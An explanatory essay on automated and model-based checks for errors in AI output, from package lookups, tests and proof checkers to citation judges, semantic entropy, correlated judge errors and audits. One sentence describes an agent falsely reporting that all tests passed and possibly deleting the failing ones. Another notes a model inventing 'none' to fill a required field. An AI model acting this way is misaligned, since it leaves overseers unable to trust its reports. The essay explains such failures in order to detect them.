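Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to close this gap with a second stage that examines registered packages for warning signs. Their system flagged 179 package references, and 90 of these pointed to names that existed on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed half of them. That share is probably too high, because 54 of the 90 flags came from six names that programmers correctly write in import lines for well-known packages, such as "pil" for Pillow. The second stage also relied mainly on the number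 of people maintaining the package and whether it linked to a GitHub page, both of which an attacker could arrange.

### Running the code

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argued that invented functions should worry programmers less than other errors, especially code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. He used "hallucination" narrowly, to mean references to code that doesn't exist. When a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message. The programmer can fix the call or paste the message back into the chatbot, and an agent that runs its own code can correct the mistake without help. A false sentence in prose produces no such message.

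Running a program tests only the lines that are executed. Suppose a model writes a payment program in Python that calls an invented function, but only when a bank fails to respond. Python doesn't look for the function until it reaches that line, so every ordinary payment succeeds. If a bank fails to respond once in 1,000 payments, 50 randomly chosen test payments will miss the error about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 3,000 test payments. Even then, the failure could go unnoticed if the program is written to ignore errors and carry on.

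Willison's claim that running the code makes invented functions "instantly obvious" is therefore too strong. But he also wrote that he had often regretted assuming a rarely used branch worked, and he urged programmers to test their code by hand. For the payment program, that means simulating a bank that doesn't respond.

A compiler can find the error without any simulation. In languages such as Java and Rust, it checks the whole program before anything runs and reports any call to a function that doesn't exist, even one the program would rarely reach. Python programmers can get some of this protection from a type checker, a separate tool that works out what kind of data each part of the program handles, but it can miss an invented function where it can't determine the kind of data. Both tools can also miss mistakes that use real functions. If a model swaps the sender's and recipient's account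 numbers, and both are stored as text, neither tool reports an error and the money goes the wrong way.

Willison's argument covers whole libraries as well as functions, but invented packages are a more serious exception to it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that installing a package can let its publisher run any code on the user's machine. If an attacker has registered the invented name, installing the package to see whether it works causes the harm. A programmer can limit the damage by trying unfamiliar packages on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private files.

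### Code that passes its tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can catch errors that a compiler can't, where the code runs but gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Software applies the patch and runs tests that failed before the patch and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The second group helps catch patches that fix one problem but create another.

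Tests can reject good code. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. A test that looks for the error message "File not found" will reject a patch that prints "No such file".

Tests can also accept code that a project's maintainers, the people who run it, would reject. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimated how often this happens. METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models as if they were real submissions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, and METR treated that rate as a perfect score to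 allow for disagreement between reviewers.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. The gap was much larger when METR converted the results into the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although METR warns that this estimate is less stable.

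This doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the project, and better tests could have caught these errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who needs a working program might accept them, while a maintainer who has to work with the code for years might not. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the proportion may have changed since.

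METR's reviewers didn't know who had written each patch, so a general dislike of AI can't easily explain their decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) did find such a dislike when it asked programmers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed automated checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that the AI's changes contained more errors.

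Tests are also less informative when the same model writes the tests and the code. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and the model misreads this as more than $50. It will probably write a test that expects a delivery charge on a $50 order, and its code will pass. The code would fail a test that a person wrote from the shop's policy.

Rerunning the tests can also expose an agent's false report that they all passed, provided that the agent hasn't deleted the ones that failed.

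### Recalculation and rules

Software can also redo a calculation and compare its answer with the model's. If a model adds expenses of $1,240, $860 and $415 and gets $2,615, the software gets $2,515 and flags the total. But if the model had misread a $680 receipt as $860, a total of $2,515 would pass, because it is the correct sum of the figures the model used. To catch the misreading, the software has to check those figures against the receipts.

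A units check carries the units through the calculation along with the numbers. Dividing 300 milligrams of a drug by a body weight of 60 kilograms gives 5 milligrams per kilogram, so the check can flag an answer in milligrams per litre. It can't flag a wrong body weight, because the units would be the same.

Other checks apply fixed rules, such as that a contract can't end before it starts or that February never has 30 days. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN depends on the other 12, so a program can detect any single wrong digit without consulting a catalogue. About one in ten invented numbers would still pass by chance, and the real ISBN of a different book would always pass.

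Checks for required fields can catch omissions, which most other automated checks miss. If a hospital's template has a separate box for each of a medicine's five main warnings, software can reject a summary that leaves one empty. This works only if somebody has listed the warnings in advance. A required field can also lead a model to invent content. If the model finds nothing about a patient's allergies, it may write "none" to complete the form, so the template should accept "unknown".

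### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the strictest check of this kind. Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language the software can read, and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. An AI-written proof may convince a human reader while citing a theorem that doesn't exist or skipping a difficult case, and Lean would catch either mistake. Lean does let an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" to fill in later, but it then issues a warning, which anyone relying on the proof has to look for.

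Lean can't confirm that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a model translates a claim about prime numbers into Lean and adds the condition that the number is even and greater than 2. No prime meets that condition, so almost any conclusion about such primes is true, and Lean will accept the proof. Familiar notation can also have a different meaning in Lean. For the counting numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so it can prove that subtraction never gives a negative result. That proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to ordinary subtraction. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original claim, although reading one statement is usually much quicker than checking a long proof.

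### What these checks can catch

Looking up a record or running the output catches an error only if the result would be different with the error corrected. For example, a lookup finds a real paper whether the sentence citing it reports its findings correctly or reverses them. Searching more databases would not reveal the reversal, because they contain the same paper.

The rule also helps in choosing a better check, one whose result would differ between the two versions. The table gives some examples. Somebody has to think of each error in advance, and the last error in the table has no automatic test of this kind.

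| Error | Check that passes it | Check whose result would change |
|---|---|---|
| A real quotation that leaves out the word "no" before it | Search for the quoted words | Comparison of the whole sentence |
| Installing "tabula" to read PDF files | Registry lookup | Test that extracts a table from a sample PDF |
| An invented function in a rarely used branch | Ordinary run of the program | Compiler, or a test that forces the branch to run |
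| A misread figure in a correct sum | Recalculation from the report | Recalculation from the receipts |
| A theorem with an impossible condition | Proof checker | Search for one example that meets the condition |
| A missing warning in an accurate summary | Search for each sentence in the leaflet | Required list of warnings |
| An accurate summary with misleading emphasis | All of the above | None |

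## Checks that rely on a model's judgement

A lookup can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the claim attached to it. A language model can check that by comparing the paper with the claim. Models can also look for signs of doubt in an answer that has no source, or review another model's work. But unlike a registry or a compiler, a model can make the same kinds of errors it is checking for.

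### Checking claims against their sources

Support checks like the one in HalluHard split an answer into claims, fetch the source each claim cites, and ask a judge model whether the source supports the claim.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can be very accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, though another 13 (3.2%) made no sense alone, as "She won it in 1998" would without a name. A split can also lose meaning even when every piece is accurate. "The company cut its prices, so sales rose" contains two facts and a claim about cause. If the software lists only the two facts, the claim about cause goes unchecked, and a source that reports both facts but credits the rise to good weather will seem to support the whole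 sentence. *ElementCheck* (2026) cites earlier findings that verdicts depend on how finely and faithfully an answer is split. Its method aims to rely less on splitting by checking factual elements within each sentence.

Retrieval can fail by giving the judge too little of the source. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI research reports that needs excerpts from the cited papers, but the judge can award half credit when only a title is available. A title can show that a paper is on the right subject, but it seldom shows what the paper found.

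Extra information can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if cited documents were still in force. Given a correct record of which documents had been replaced, the judges did nearly as well as a lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they had with the documents' text alone, and they usually didn't mention a problem. A label warning that the record was unverified or incomplete reversed most of this drop for three of the four judges, but it also brought back their false alarms.

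The results also depend on which judge is used. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five judges on the same cited answers from AI research systems, and the measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The judges largely agreed on which citations were sound but not on which to flag. When three of them were compared in pairs, their agreement on flagged citations was between 0.27 and 0.30, where 1 means that both judges flagged exactly the same ones.

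The team also tested the judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Judge | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

These rates don't hold for other kinds of text. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flagged 75% of the supported claims here, but at most about 18% of all the citations in the research systems' answers. A judge therefore needs testing on the kind of text it will check.

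Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the judge's cut-off. Suppose people have found 99 unsupported citations, and the judge scores each one for how likely the source is to support the claim. To catch 90% of such errors, the developer sets the cut-off at the 90th lowest score and flags every citation at or below it. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, if it comes from the same mix of cases as the 99. If the new errors are subtler than the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds. A poor judge can also meet the target, but only by flagging many supported citations.

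#### Agreement with people

Human judgements are the usual standard for these checks, but people disagree with models, and with each other, about what counts as support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 entries in a research competition. The model's and the judges' labels matched exactly 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch and 72% when they edited the model's labels. The higher figure may partly reflect judges deferring to the labels they were shown.

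Most disagreements were about partial support. Another person who reassessed disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. The original judges had sometimes read the passages carelessly, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong.

Experts also disagree about whole reports. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank competing AI research reports by overall quality. The experts' rankings agreed with one another 55% of the time, and with the model judge's scores 51.6% of the time. An overall ranking mixes citation support with everything else a reader values, so the researchers recommend that experts assess each measure separately.

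Other studies report closer agreement. They use kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found values from 0.79 to 0.88 on five tasks classifying citations in AI search answers. These figures aren't directly comparable with the percentages above, and some labels are easier to agree on than others.

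A common mistake is to treat a claim as refuted because the source doesn't mention it. If a biography doesn't mention a prize, for example, a judge may wrongly take that as evidence that its subject never won it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checked an encyclopaedia written by a model, found that people and the judge agreed least on claims that the judge had marked "refuted".

Some tests of judges score them against answers from other models. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 claims with citations, using reference labels produced by a council of six models. It found no statistically clear difference between the judges in assessing factual support, which suggests a cheaper judge may be good enough. However, the test would have counted any mistake a judge shared with the council as correct.

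Even a perfect check of whether a source supports a statement would pass a false statement if the source contained the same error. Such a check also doesn't work on claims without a source.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

When there is no source to check, software can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked repeatedly what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

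Comparing the wording of the answers would raise too many alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore uses a language model to group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. The standard version estimates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers with meaning c, so it also works on models whose makers don't reveal those probabilities.

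Suppose ten samples split 4, 3 and 3 over three meanings. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different meanings would give the maximum for ten samples, about 2.30. If the three meanings contradict one another, at least six of the ten answers are wrong, so a warning is justified. It applies to the question as a whole, however, and doesn't show which of the three meanings is right.

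If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. A correct answer repeated ten times also scores 0, so the method can't distinguish the two cases. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same point with five samples and notes that language models are very good at repeating a wrong response. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

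These zero-entropy errors differ from persistent errors, which no rewording corrects, though the wrong answer can vary from sample to sample. A recoverable error can also have zero entropy, if the model gives the same wrong answer every time until someone rewords the question. Sampling answers to several wordings could expose some of these recoverable errors, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method.

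Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and three alternative methods achieved 69% to 70%. This is a useful improvement, but the method still misranks about a fifth of such pairs. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are also several generations old.

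Grouping can go wrong as well. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm, although both answers were right.

Long answers need extra steps. The software splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim could answer. It then samples three new answers to each question and compares them with the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and it worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

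An invented claim in a long answer can also make later ones harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four small Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. For example, if a model has invented a birthplace, it may describe a childhood there with little variation between samples. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a missed error, since that depends on the cut-off. But the result is a reason to test detectors on whole answers as well as on isolated facts.

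### Signals of the model's own uncertainty

A simpler approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Kim and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Models from several families often gave high scores to wrong answers. When the models declined to answer, their scores were almost always near zero, which added little information beyond the refusal itself.

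Farquhar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. The model wrote several possible answers, then judged whether its main answer was true, and the score was the probability the model gave to "true". Semantic entropy beat this method, among others, but the method seemed to improve with model size, so it might do better on today's systems.

Other detectors examine the model's internal activity rather than its text. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations, and train a small classifier, often called a probe, to recognise patterns that accompany errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that activations can carry information about whether an answer is correct even when the wording is overconfident. Some probes estimate semantic entropy directly, without sampling many answers, and others flag claims in long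 answers.

A probe can fail on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on a model's final internal state, and its performance fell when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Probes also require access to the model's internals, so the developer of a closed model can use one, but a customer who receives only text can't.

### How well detectors find persistent errors

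In their October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Two small open models answered short factual questions without access to outside sources. Seven of the detectors relied on uncertainty in the model's words, its internal activity or the variation between its sampled answers. The table shows the average share of wrong answers that these seven missed. Its two columns differ in how the errors were labelled. One labelling is based only on prompts that demanded an answer, and the other adds a prompt that invited the model to reply "I don't know".

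| Kind of error | Missed, answer-only prompts | Missed, with the invitation added |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Recoverable | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

When invited to admit ignorance, the model expressed uncertainty on most of the questions it had persistently answered wrong. It kept asserting wrong answers to the rest, and the detectors missed half of those errors.

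The detectors had not got worse, because in both cases they were applied only to the original questions. The invitation changed only how Kim and colleagues sorted the errors. The overall miss rate, weighted by group size, is about 35% in both columns. The invitation probably separated out the questions on which the model showed some detectable uncertainty and left those on which it showed little. A developer who adds such an invitation to a product may therefore get fewer confident errors, but an uncertainty detector would be a poor way to find those that remain.

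Miss rates also varied widely between methods. For persistent errors, the standard deviation was 26 percentage points without the invitation and 34 with it. With only seven methods, the rise in the average miss rate from 34% to 50% is suggestive but imprecise. The miss rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

The best detector depended on the type of error. Detectors that analyze the model's words were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors, which contain no verbal cue. Among the uncertainty detectors, those that analyze internal activity were best at finding persistent errors. Each group contained only a few methods, so this ranking is tentative and needs further research.

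On average, the detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. A test that counts such answers as hallucinations can inflate a detector's results. Flagging "I'm not sure, maybe 1974" is of little use to a reader who can already see the doubt.

Correcting persistent errors was harder than detecting them. Under the answer-only labels, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the added material contains the fact the model lacks, since a page about the right subject may not include it.

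The 34% and 50% miss rates may not hold for a leading chatbot in late 2026. Larger models know more, so their remaining errors may have different causes. Many also search the web and can misread a page that contains the right answer. A closed-book test gives the model no page to read, so it can't measure how well a detector would catch a misreading. It also doesn't cover long answers or agents' reports of their work.

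### A second model as reviewer

A second model may detect an error even when the first shows no sign of uncertainty, but without a source to check against, it must have learned the relevant fact. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on about 90,000 examples, most of which contained errors that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose. On the team's own test set, it correctly classified outputs as sound or faulty 89% of the time. But it often passed outputs with factual errors, which the team attributes mainly to the detector's lack of background knowledge.

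A model that reviews another model's writing may share its mistakes, even if the reviewer knows more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random from the three wrong options. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

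This affects models that grade other models. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grader were marked correct. The results understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the grader had got wrong. A weak model reviewing a stronger one can therefore both miss errors and flag correct answers as wrong.

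To see how much shared errors weaken agreement, suppose two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and each is wrong 10% of the time. If e is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If the reviewers' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both are wrong 1% of the time, so about 1.2% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. If ρ is 0.56, both are wrong 6% of the time, and about 6.6% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. In that case, adding the second reviewer cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.6% on the cases where they agree, while someone who assumed independence would expect 1.2%.

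The value of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The team converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten smaller judges with an average correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5. For the three leading models, it gives 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than their individual average of 92%.

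Hossain and colleagues asked the judges which of two responses was better, so their correlations may not hold for fact-checking. Some of the shared errors could also be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong label would make every accurate model appear wrong on the same question. When the team added random mistakes to the key, the correlation among the ten smaller judges barely changed. But a few bad labels could matter more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

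*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody can tell which model is best until the answers are marked. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote often overruled a correct answer.

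Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models in general often agreed on wrong answers. Sharing a developer raised that agreement by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no benefit from mixing model families. Shared errors exceeded the level expected from independent models by 10.3 points for models with a common lineage and 11.6 points for the others.

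A second model can still add more than another sample from the first. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities. Thirty estimates from one model typically carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.3 independent estimates, while thirty from different models carried as much information as 1.65.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, for reasoning problems, picking the answer most models agree on can work better than using a model trained to score each step. The benefit depends on the models making different errors. Independent mistakes in a maths problem often lead to different numbers, so two models reaching the same six-digit answer is better evidence than two models both replying "supported". The number could still be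 wrong if both models misread the question in the same way.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement to the person checking. If two models give different years for the opening of a bridge, at least one is wrong, and the checker can look up the date.

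## Estimating the errors that checks miss

An output that has passed every check usually still contains errors. A good first step in estimating how many is to work out which kinds of error the checks could have caught.

### Sorting errors

Software can do most of the checking for a given kind of error if some record or test covers the claim, is independent of the model, and would give a different result if the output were wrong. Otherwise, a person has to check the output, or someone has to estimate how many errors were missed.

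| Kind of error | Likely check | Different result if wrong? | Independent of the model? | Covers the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Index search | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the index includes that kind of source |
| Claim that a real source doesn't support | Second model reads the source | Often | Partly | Yes, if it has the full text |
| Wrong total | Recalculation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the figures that went into it |
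| Outdated claim | Current database | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody keeps a record of that fact |
| Omission | Check of every sentence in the output | No | Varies | No, because no sentence contains the missing fact |
| Good answer to the wrong question | Rerun of the calculation | No | Yes | No, it covers the sum but not the choice of question |
| Poor judgement | Comparison with a guideline | Rarely | Yes | No, it covers the rule but not whether the rule suits the case |

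Independent checks matter because a model is a poor judge of its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's, with an average blind spot rate of 64.5%.

Checks usually miss the last three errors in the table because of poor coverage. Software that goes through an output claim by claim doesn't look for facts the output leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical notes that each contained one error. A judge model scored each note, with and without its error, against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the judge, the note with the error scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%.

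The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both versions missed most of the notes with omissions.

These misses matter because AI medical records seem to omit more than they invent. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which examined ward records for poisoning patients, GPT-5.1 made about as many fabrications as physicians (an average of 0.24 versus 0.28 per record) but about twice as many omissions (1.45 versus 0.68). Not every omission is harmful, though. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invented item in 50 drafts, and physicians writing by hand left out the same six items in 58%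 of their notes.

A model can also calculate correctly but answer the wrong question. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which someone asks how many of an organisation's sites in one state hold a chemical. The model counts the rows that name the state in the location column and gets 2. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears in the site's code. Only somebody who knows the data would notice the error, because recalculation would give 2 again, as would repeated sampling if the model read the question the same way each time.

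Checking recommendations against guidelines can miss poor judgement. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed about 20 recommendations on breathing support. They found 95% consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. A program that compared each recommendation with the guidelines would have passed nearly all of them. The sample is very small, and some of the disagreement came from mistakes or gaps in the model's explanations, so poor judgement doesn't explain the whole 30-point gap.

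### A batch of 1,000 claims

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 150 are wrong. Automated checks run on every claim, and someone corrects each error the checks catch. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows from the earlier evidence that checks are best at finding invented references.

| Kind of error | Errors | Share caught | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 40 | 95% | 38 | 2 |
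| Claims that a real source does not support | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Errors of reasoning or number | 30 | 40% | 12 | 18 |
| Outdated claims | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **150** | **53%** | **80** | **70** |

With the checks, the hallucination rate fell from 4% to 0.2% counting only invented content, and from 15% to 7% counting any wrong output. Both final rates correctly describe the same text, but people who used different definitions would disagree about how common hallucinations were and how much the checks had helped.

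The table also shows that a perfect reference check would remove two more errors, while raising the catch rate for unsupported claims from 50% to 80% would remove 18. A team that tracked only invented references might keep improving the check that already misses the fewest errors.

Even the 7% rate excludes omissions, because it covers only the 1,000 claims in the text. If the text left out ten important warnings, neither rate would change.

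### False alarms

The batch example assumed that the checks never flag a correct claim. Suppose instead that 5% of claims are wrong, and that a check catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct claims. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

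Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, mark real errors, so most of the warnings a reviewer sees are mistaken. The check is still useful, because an unflagged claim is much less likely to be wrong than the average claim. Of the 865 claims without a flag, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all claims.

The flags become less reliable as the model improves. If only 1% of claims were wrong, the same check would flag 8 errors and 99 correct claims, so about 12 in 13 flags would be false alarms. A reviewer might reasonably stop reading them, and in practice the check would then catch no errors.

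When software withholds every answer it flags, false alarms also keep correct answers from users. The scoring system that Venkat and Anjali audited withheld 35.7% of the correct answers on one set of database questions. On a second set, a simpler rule based mainly on agreement between repeated answers cut that share from 49.0% to 8.8%.

The share of claims that a check flags is therefore not an error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a judge's raw figure with its own rates of mistakes. If f is the share flagged, s the catch rate and a the share of correct claims flagged, then

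error rate = (f − a) / (s − a)

In the example, this gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or an error rate of 5%. The result depends heavily on a. If the check flagged 12% of correct claims instead of 10%, the same 13.5% would imply an error rate of only 2.2%. Anyone who uses the formula needs good measurements of how often the check flags correct claims and how often it flags wrong ones.

### Planted errors

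Measuring a checker's catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this to test a GPT-5 system that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. They made three copies of each of five published papers that team members had helped write, and planted six mistakes in each copy. The system caught an average of 60% of the 90 mistakes over three runs.

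They also checked 316 of the system's flags on 60 published papers and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real mistakes. Across 2,500 published papers, the system raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper. These figures allow an estimate of the total:

mistakes per paper = flags × share of flags that are real / catch rate = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

The system found about 3.9 of these mistakes, so it missed about 2.6 per paper. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used the same kind of correction to estimate hallucination rates in 30 languages.

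The estimate of 2.6 missed mistakes is rough. Even if the 90 mistakes were independent, chance alone could put the true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and the number missed from about 3.9 to 1.7. The real uncertainty is larger because the mistakes came from only five papers, and a system that struggles with one paper's subject may miss several mistakes in it. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), an apparent improvement in catching planted software defects across eight cases was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for defects in the same case being related.

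A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because a real mistake in a published paper has already got past its authors and reviewers. If the system caught only 40% of real mistakes, it would have missed about 5.8 per paper instead of 2.6. Bianchi and colleagues treat the system's count as conservative. Every review system tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

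It is hard to create errors that test a check well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that leading models caught them easily. Better errors required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In a small test reported in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model caught 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 plausible reversals of meaning. A team that plants absurd errors will therefore tend to overestimate its catch rate for the errors that matter.

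The checker should not know how many errors to expect. When *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) told GPT-5.4 the number of errors in a passage, the model's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for matching the actual errors stayed at 0.20. The model repeated the number it was given without getting better at finding errors.

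### A random audit of what passed

Planted errors measure the check, while a random audit measures the output that people will actually use. Someone draws a random sample of claims that passed and examines each one by hand. If the audit finds no errors in n claims, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample of 300 passed claims contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among all passed claims is about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives the approximate limit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that getting the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 results with no errors.

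In the earlier batch of 1,000, the checks passed 920 claims, and 70 of those were wrong. An audit of 300 of the passed claims would find about 23 errors, enough for a useful estimate of the rate of errors of all kinds. But there is a 45% chance that the sample would include neither of the two invented references, in which case an auditor who counted only invented content could report no errors.

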